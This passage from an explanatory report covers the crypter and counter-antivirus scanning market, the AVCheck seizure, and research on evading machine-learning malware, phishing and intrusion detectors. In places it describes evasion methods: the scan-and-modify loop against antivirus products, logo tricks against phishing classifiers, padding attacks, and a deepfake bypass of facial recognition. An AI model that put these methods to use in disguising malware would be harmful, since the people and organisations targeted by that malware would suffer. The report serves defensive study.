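| ImComplexed | $1,000 for one file, $2,500 or $6,000 a month | The same |
| n1k7 | $20 for one program file | $40 for one file |

These are advertised prices, and what customers get for them varies. Krebs on Security found that most people who start a crypting service aren't very good at it and soon go out of business. In one dispute on a criminal forum, a buyer claimed to have paid ImComplexed $6,000 for an undetectable crypter and $2,500 for a digital certificate that turned out to be unusable. Another buyer paid $6,119 for a month's access to ASMCrypt and a remote-control program, and complained that the seller took three weeks to set it up. That buyer eventually got half the money back.

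The number of independent sellers may also be smaller than it seems. Another name in Recorded Future's survey has the same price list as ImComplexed, up to the $20,000 package, so it may belong to a reseller or the same person. Intel 471 has seen sellers advertise under several names to attract more attention.

Only some sellers appear to earn much. Recorded Future estimates that the person behind VIP Crypt has made about $83,000 in 15 years and ImComplexed about $167,000 in six. The seller of ASMCrypt has made an estimated $3.6 million in five years, but also rents out malware for $5,000 a month. All three figures could be too low if the sellers received untraced payments.

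The Australian Cyber Security Centre says crypters let people with minimal technical knowledge take part in cybercrime, but Recorded Future says high prices and reputation checks often limit crypter services to established criminals. Both can be true, since a beginner can afford a $30 service but probably not one that costs $6,000 a month.

### Testing malware in private

Criminals who test disguised malware on VirusTotal risk exposing it, because VirusTotal shares submitted files with antivirus companies. Counter-antivirus services offer similar scans but promise not to share the files. The customer disguises the malware, scans it, changes whatever the scan flags and repeats until enough products fail to detect it. This is a query attack on copies of the products, and it avoids the kind of query monitoring described earlier.

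Sellers also use the scans to persuade customers, who can't tell from an advertisement whether a crypter works. They often include a scan report with the disguised file. In June 2023, the seller of VIP Crypt claimed that 18 of the 25 products on the scanning service AVCheck had flagged a remote-control program before it was disguised, and none afterwards. On another service, the seller reported a fall from 11 of 21 products to one. These are the seller's own results for a single program, chosen to attract customers.

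Scanning is cheap. Scan4You, one of the largest services until it closed in 2017, charged 15 cents for a single scan or $30 a month for up to 100,000, according to *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* by the antivirus company Trend Micro. At the full monthly allowance, each scan cost 0.03 cents. Trend Micro estimates that Scan4You could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, the equivalent of 500 monthly subscriptions, and considers this a poor income by the standards of cybercrime.

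The harm to victims was far greater. One Scan4You customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from US shops, and the theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer connected Scan4You directly to Citadel, a malware toolkit, so that Citadel users could scan their files without visiting the Scan4You website. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes both cases. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion.

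Scan4You was also less private than it claimed. Customers could use it to check whether security products would block a web address, and some of those checks went to Trend Micro's servers. Trend Micro could therefore see some of the customers' activity, and it was in close contact with the FBI from 2014 until the operators' arrest in 2017.

### The seizure of AVCheck

Krebs on Security argued in 2023 that the police should pay more attention to crypting services. A successful service receives malware before criminals release it and is in regular contact with the people who write it. Investigators who infiltrate the service could learn about new malware early, and closing it could slow many criminal groups.

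On 27 May 2025, US authorities, working with Finnish and Dutch police, seized four web domains and the server behind them. The domains belonged to AVCheck and related crypting services, including Cryptor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators had made undercover purchases to confirm that the services were designed for crime, and had found email addresses and other data linking them to known ransomware groups.

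One of those groups was Ryuk, according to court filings cited in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. The FBI also linked Cryptor to at least 37 other investigations in 29 of its field offices.

Besides closing AVCheck, Dutch police set up a fake login page to confront and warn its customers, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. The investigation also produced evidence about the people who ran and used the services. In January 2026, Dutch authorities announced the arrest of a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on suspicion of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). He had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time the site was seized.

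Criminals still seem to have had ways to test malware after the seizure. The security firm eSentire saw them move to other scanning services and named five they were using, though it didn't say how many customers moved. One of the five, KleenScan, had advertised on a hacking forum less than two weeks before the seizure. KleenScan was the most common choice among the sellers in Recorded Future's later survey.

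Trend Micro, by contrast, concluded that most Scan4You customers stopped using such services altogether after it closed. It had expected them to switch to the largest remaining competitor, but saw no considerable growth there. However, its evidence came from checks of web addresses, so it could have missed customers who went on scanning files elsewhere.

There is also little sign that the seizure made disguises more expensive. It took place between the two price surveys, and three of the four sellers in the table charged the same in both. The fourth doubled its price per file from $20 to $40, possibly for unrelated reasons. The comparison leaves out sellers who went out of business between the surveys. Scan prices would be a more direct measure of the seizure's effect, since scanning was AVCheck's main business, but neither survey tracked them.

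At least seven of the 24 sellers in Recorded Future's survey started after the seizure. Crypting services often fail quickly, so some of these may have replaced others that closed. Without a count of closures, it isn't possible to say whether supply grew or shrank.

### Why the price of a crypter is not the price of beating a learned detector

Antivirus products combine learned models with other defences. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to turn on signatures, file reputation checks and rules that look for suspicious patterns, and to monitor how programs behave. A crypter has to disguise malware well enough to get past whichever of these the victim uses. If the disguise costs $100, that price doesn't show how hard the learned model is to evade, because the model might account for most of the difficulty or hardly any of it.

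Some of the money pays for things other than disguising the malware. One seller in the Recorded Future survey charges $500 a month for an ordinary crypter and $2,500 for one with a code-signing certificate, which makes a file look as if it comes from a verified company. The extra $2,000 may help buyers evade learned detectors as well as reputation checks, because a learned detector may also treat a valid signature as a sign that a file is benign. Another seller charges $145 a month for a shared crypter and $2,000 for a tool that shuts down entire antivirus products.

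Some products may well be harder to evade than others. In April 2026, ImComplexed claimed to get malware past most of them, but said the main exception was the security company CrowdStrike, whose product would take additional techniques to evade. It's unclear from the claim which part of the product made it harder to evade.

A researcher could learn more by buying new crypters, the tools that disguise malware, at several prices and testing them against one security product with its learned model on and then off. De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo left buying an up-to-date crypter to future work because it costs money and paying criminals raises legal and ethical problems.

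## What attackers are seen to do, and how much model robustness matters

Criminals buy crypters and test the results on scanning services, but records of these sales don't show how the sellers find changes that evade detection. Many published attacks use a detector's gradient or send it thousands of queries. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers usually rely on simple tricks instead.

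### Phishing pages that confused a deployed detector

Their main evidence comes from a security company's phishing detector. The detector runs several image classifiers on screenshots of web pages to identify logos, compare each page with known ones and look for input forms. If the result is uncertain, an analyst checks the page.

Apruzzese and colleagues limited their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for pages that might be deliberate attempts to mislead a classifier. They stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had found 100. The other 4,500 pages they viewed were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because they showed a new logo. The table lists the tricks found in the 100 pages.

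| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires access to the classifiers.

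The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. Analysts never saw the pages that it confidently passed as harmless. Biggio and colleagues expected a sensible attacker to aim well below the detector's threshold, which would produce such pages. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, so they could have missed changes too small to see in a screenshot.

### The easiest route to the goal

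Attackers have good reasons to prefer simple changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and have to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers don't mind noticeable changes as long as they can enjoy the match, so pirates crop the picture or film a television screen instead of calculating a change too small to notice.

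Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they can submit. The most constrained attacker is given a particular item and can make only changes that nobody can detect. Malware authors have much more freedom and can even choose which file to start from.

That choice alone can be enough. The EMBER model missed about 7% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If an attacker has 20 different programs that do the same job, and the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one already passes is

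1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%.

In reality the programs would probably resemble each other, so the chance would be lower. But an attacker who finds one that passes doesn't need to disguise anything.

Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised defences against small changes to images. They exempted some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusions, which made more realistic assumptions about attackers.

Attackers can also evade a detector without knowing how it works if they know enough about the material it examines. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The contestants could see each detector's score but not how it worked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

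The winners needed the fewest queries, but they were two people who took all 42 days of the competition. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days. That is up to 84 person-days compared with 12, although nobody recorded the hours they worked. The fourth team seems to have automated its many queries, which probably took little human effort. Counting only queries, as many studies do, would therefore make the winners' attack look the easiest, although it may have taken the most labour.

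In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark on all of them, not calculating an evasive change. He also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when many attacks that are more common already get past detection.

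### How much missing reports can show

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning".

So few reports could mean that such attacks are rare, or that they rarely become public. If n attacks succeed and each has an independent chance r of leading to a public report, the chance of seeing no reports at all is

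(1 − r)ⁿ.

If 500 attacks succeeded and each had a 1% chance of being reported, the probability of seeing no reports would be less than 1%. If each had only a 0.1% chance, that probability would be about 61%. Nobody knows the real chance of a report, but there are reasons to think it is small. A detector raises no alarm when it passes a malicious item. A victim who later finds the malware may never learn why the detector missed it, and a security company has little to gain from publicising the failure.

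In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. The data include only messages that recipients recognised and reported, so those that fooled the recipients as well are missing.

To examine the messages, Boulila and colleagues had to build a tool to overcome cloaking, in which a phishing site shows harmless content to security scanners and the real page to victims. Adversarial training wouldn't help against this kind of evasion, because the classifier never receives the real page.

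The 100 phishing pages are better evidence than the lack of incident reports, because the researchers looked at actual attempts. But if gradient attacks had produced 3% of such pages, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20. It is also hard to tell from a finished page how it was made, and Apruzzese and colleagues write that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. In slides for a 2023 talk, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

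The evidence that attackers use simple changes is therefore fairly strong, while the evidence that they don't use more sophisticated ones is weak.

### Why network intrusion detection is a hard target

Gradient attacks look least practical against systems that watch a company's network traffic for break-ins. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons. Attackers don't have white-box access to the deployed model, outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it, and dependencies between its features limit the possible changes.

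A connection that sends 5,000 bytes in ten packets over two seconds has an average packet size of 500 bytes and a rate of 2,500 bytes per second. An attacker who adds 1,000 bytes to the same packets, without changing their timing, raises the average to 600 bytes and the rate to 3,000 bytes per second. Following a gradient might increase the total without changing the average or the number of packets, but no connection can have that combination of values.

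Attackers also get little feedback from the detector. It may alert staff without blocking anything, or staff may block the attacker hours later for another reason. If malware suddenly loses contact with its operator, the operator can't easily tell whether the detector caught it or somebody switched off the computer. Such unclear feedback makes it hard to carry out an attack that needs thousands of queries.

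A detector may also change over time, so an attack that an intruder has slowly tuned to one version may fail against the next. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that earlier reviews of evasion attacks overlooked such changes in modern models. However, ordinary monthly updates gave almost no protection against white-box attacks in McFadden and colleagues' Android tests.

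An attacker can still make a change blindly and hope that it works. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* considers such changes the most practical attacks in this setting, because they need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. It concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit here. This supports testing intrusion detectors against blind changes first, but it doesn't show that the detectors are hard to evade.

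### The case for defending the whole system

An attacker usually has to get past more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers that Facebook uses against spam:

- The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, which makes rapid query attacks difficult.
- The access layer looks for fake or hijacked accounts and stolen permissions.
- The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting faster than ordinary users do.
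- The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a model that recognises nudity.

Most research on evasion is about models like those in the last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may have a lower posting limit. A separate system then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a test for bots or wait.

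Layers of detection often miss the same attacks, which makes combining them less effective. For example, a spammer who hijacks a real person's account may look normal to several layers at once. If four layers each missed 30% of attacks, about 0.8% (0.3⁴) would get through if their mistakes were independent, but 30% would get through if all four missed the same attacks.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue that researchers give attackers too many advantages and expect too much of defenders. Standard tests isolate the model from the system around it and give the attacker unlimited access. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand every attack, including future ones, without help from monitoring or access controls. All 31 evasion defences in a widely available IBM software toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs.

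The main example in Eykholt and colleagues' paper is an attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2023 on a hospital system that looks for staff opening patients' records improperly. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who opens other records as cover for the one they want. The attack requires white-box access to the detector, which hospital staff would normally have no way to get, and information about what other staff have opened. In the version with partial information, the attacker knows roughly 30% of a week's accesses, or 24,749. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 accesses a week, even without a day off. The doctor might also observe some of their colleagues' accesses, but not nearly enough to reach 24,749.

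Eykholt and colleagues also tested how much monitoring helps when an attacker has to query the real model. They added Blacklight, the monitor that looks for similar queries, to two image classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They then attacked both with PGD, which follows the gradient, and Square, which tries random changes to square patches and uses only the model's outputs. The table shows how many of 100 attacks succeeded before the monitor noticed them.

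| Training | Attack | No monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 100 | 41 |
| Adversarial | PGD | 100 | 7 |
| Ordinary | Square | 100 | 24 |
| Adversarial | Square | 100 | 13 |

Adversarial training alone stopped none of these attacks, because the attacker could keep trying. But it forced the attacker to make more queries, which gave the monitor more chances to detect the attack. A more robust model and a monitor therefore worked better together than either did alone.

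The PGD results are less realistic than the Square results, because an attacker with white-box access can usually run the whole attack offline. Eykholt and colleagues also found that attackers could succeed almost every time by sending enough unrelated pictures between their real queries. The researchers argue that this takes more time or money, and that an attacker who sends too few unrelated pictures will alert the defender. They claim only that monitoring slows attackers down.

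Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the economic case. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that hardening costs and p the share of items that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the hardened model handles attacks as well as it handles other items. If all mistakes cost the same, hardening breaks even when

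z = pA.

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a hardened version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build hardened models. They recommend first looking for changes to the surrounding system that would prevent the attack or limit the damage.

As in Samsinger and colleagues' comparison, the result changes when mistakes have different costs. If a missed attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same model breaks even at

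z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

Hardening can lower accuracy by up to 8.7 percentage points and still be worthwhile if k is 10, and by almost 48 points if k is 100. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it, and that a robust model may then be worthwhile.

They also add the cost of training. Suppose that a model will classify a million items, that hardening costs $100,000 and that it reduces accuracy by only 0.5 points. With equal costs for all mistakes, the hardened model makes

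1,000,000 × (0.0095 − 0.005) = 4,500

fewer mistakes, so it pays if each costs more than about $22. If hardening reduced accuracy by a full point, it would cause more mistakes than it prevented, and no price per mistake could justify it.

Some of their assumptions favour hardening and others don't. They assume that hardened detectors handle attacks as well as ordinary items, which is generous because these detectors often fail against kinds of change that were missing from training. On the other hand, Raff and colleagues say robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, while the more practical defences in the Purdue study took only a few times as long to train.

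### The case for testing against the worst attacker

Defenders who rely on secrecy, monitoring and other layers need to know what happens when one fails. Eykholt and colleagues describe several cases in which information about a model leaked. The email security company Proofpoint included its model's outputs in the headers of scanned messages. Researchers sent many messages, collected the outputs, trained a substitute model on them and used it to evade the real one. A server mistake at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, exposed source code and passwords that an attacker could have used to download information about its models.

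Eykholt and colleagues see these leaks as ordinary security failures that companies should fix. That is reasonable, but companies don't prevent every leak, and a worst-case test shows how much protection would remain after one. Some models are already public, such as the file-type model that Nasr and colleagues attacked in Gmail.

Researchers produced the Proofpoint and Clearview cases, but another case was a real crime. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app, which generates realistic fake images of people, to get past a facial recognition system and issue false tax invoices. They used a modified phone to feed the images directly to the system instead of showing them to its camera. They relied on trial and error and didn't need gradients. This is an early example of criminals using AI to evade a learned model, though the model checked identities rather than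 detecting malware.

Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument about their own attack. They accept that real attackers may not compute gradients, but point out that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This works like their gradient attack, except that the changes to try are chosen at random, and it is likely to take more attempts. Attackers who have never calculated a gradient may therefore be able to exploit a weakness that researchers find with gradients.

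Berlin's argument about engineering costs is also weaker when attackers can share a tool. Researchers have published software that attacks static malware detectors. A crypter seller who adapted it could spread the cost over hundreds of customers, who wouldn't need to understand how it works. AI coding tools could reduce the cost of adapting it further, but a demonstration of this would not be evidence that criminals are doing it.

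Part of the dispute comes from conflating what attackers know about a model with what they can change in its input. The usual robustness test for image models assumes that attackers know the model completely, which may be too generous, but lets them make only tiny changes to each pixel. That limit is too strict, because a phishing detector could pass the test and still fail when someone crops a logo. A worst-case test is more informative if it allows every change that real attackers can make, including simple ones. A detector that withstands all of those changes is safe whether attackers find them by luck or by using the model's gradients.

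The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers should test against attackers with perfect knowledge. They object mainly to studies that ignore the cost of an attack, and they warn that a complicated system isn't necessarily a robust one. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must move first, because the defender can collect examples and train on them. Waiting for evidence is therefore reasonable when early attacks do little damage and the defender can see them. It is riskier with ransomware, where the first successful attack may be very expensive.

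### A malware detector with three levels

Researchers can test a whole system against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a research system modelled on what antivirus companies disclose about their products. It has three levels:

1. A set of 236 signatures blocks known malware, and a list of known Windows files lets those files through.
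2. Boosted decision trees score the remaining files using the 2018 EMBER features.
3. A neural network examines a record of what a file does in an emulator, a program that imitates Windows.

The third level, an emulator, takes about 8.1 seconds per file, while extracting the EMBER features takes about 0.26 seconds. In the standard version of the system, every file that the first two levels don't settle goes to the emulator, including nearly all benign ones. The average file takes at least four seconds, so a single machine checking one file at a time would need more than 46 days for a million files.

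Ponte and colleagues therefore tried versions in which the second level can also clear files. These versions pass a file if its score is at most a small number δ, flag it if the score is at least 1 − δ, and send it to the emulator otherwise. For example, a file that scores 0.02 passes at once when δ is 0.037 but goes to the emulator when δ is 0.003. In some versions, they also trained the later levels only on files that the earlier ones hadn't settled, which saved training time.

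The study compared 37 versions of the system, each with a false positive rate of about 1%. Filtering made the system roughly ten times faster and hardly affected ordinary detection. One of the fastest versions still caught about 96% of malware.

The robustness test added either padding or content from benign programs to 700 malicious files. The attackers adjusted these additions against a substitute or against parts of the system they had obtained, using up to 500 queries per file, then sent the modified files to the full system. Some attackers knew nothing about the system's components, while others knew the signatures, the decision trees or both. A file counted as evasive if any attack available to that attacker worked.

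The table compares four versions.

| Version | Speed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | At least 4 seconds per file, over 100 hours to train | Most robust in almost all tests |
| Filtering during scanning, δ = 0.003 | Fast scanning, over 100 hours to train | Close to the standard version |
| Filtering during scanning and training, δ = 0.003 | Fast scanning, among the fastest to train | Catch rate less than 10% below the standard version on average |
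| Filtering during scanning and training, δ = 0.037 | Among the fastest to scan, fastest to train | Emulator level stops almost no attacks |

The last version looks best on speed and ordinary accuracy alone. But a large δ lets an attacker evade the whole system by getting a low score from the decision trees, because the system then never runs the file in the emulator. The few attacks that do reach the emulator are classified by a network trained on only 3,373 records, compared with 67,611 in the standard version.

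In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Antivirus products often store signatures on customers' computers, so an attacker may well be able to extract them. These figures support both sides of the dispute, because testing the decision trees alone would have missed most of the protection, while assuming the signatures were secret would have exaggerated it.

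Attacks can also slow the system down without evading it. Each altered file that gets past the first two levels uses several seconds of emulator time, and Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could use this to overload the system.

Ponte and colleagues recommend the standard version to organisations that can wait several seconds for each file, and filtered versions to those that can't. The results probably overstate how robust all the versions are. The attackers never queried the complete system or tried to mislead the emulator. The researchers also didn't test packing separately, although real attackers use it widely. The false positive rate of 1% is ten times the limit Nguyen and colleagues gave for production systems. None of the 37 versions used adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show how much a hardened model would have added to the other levels.
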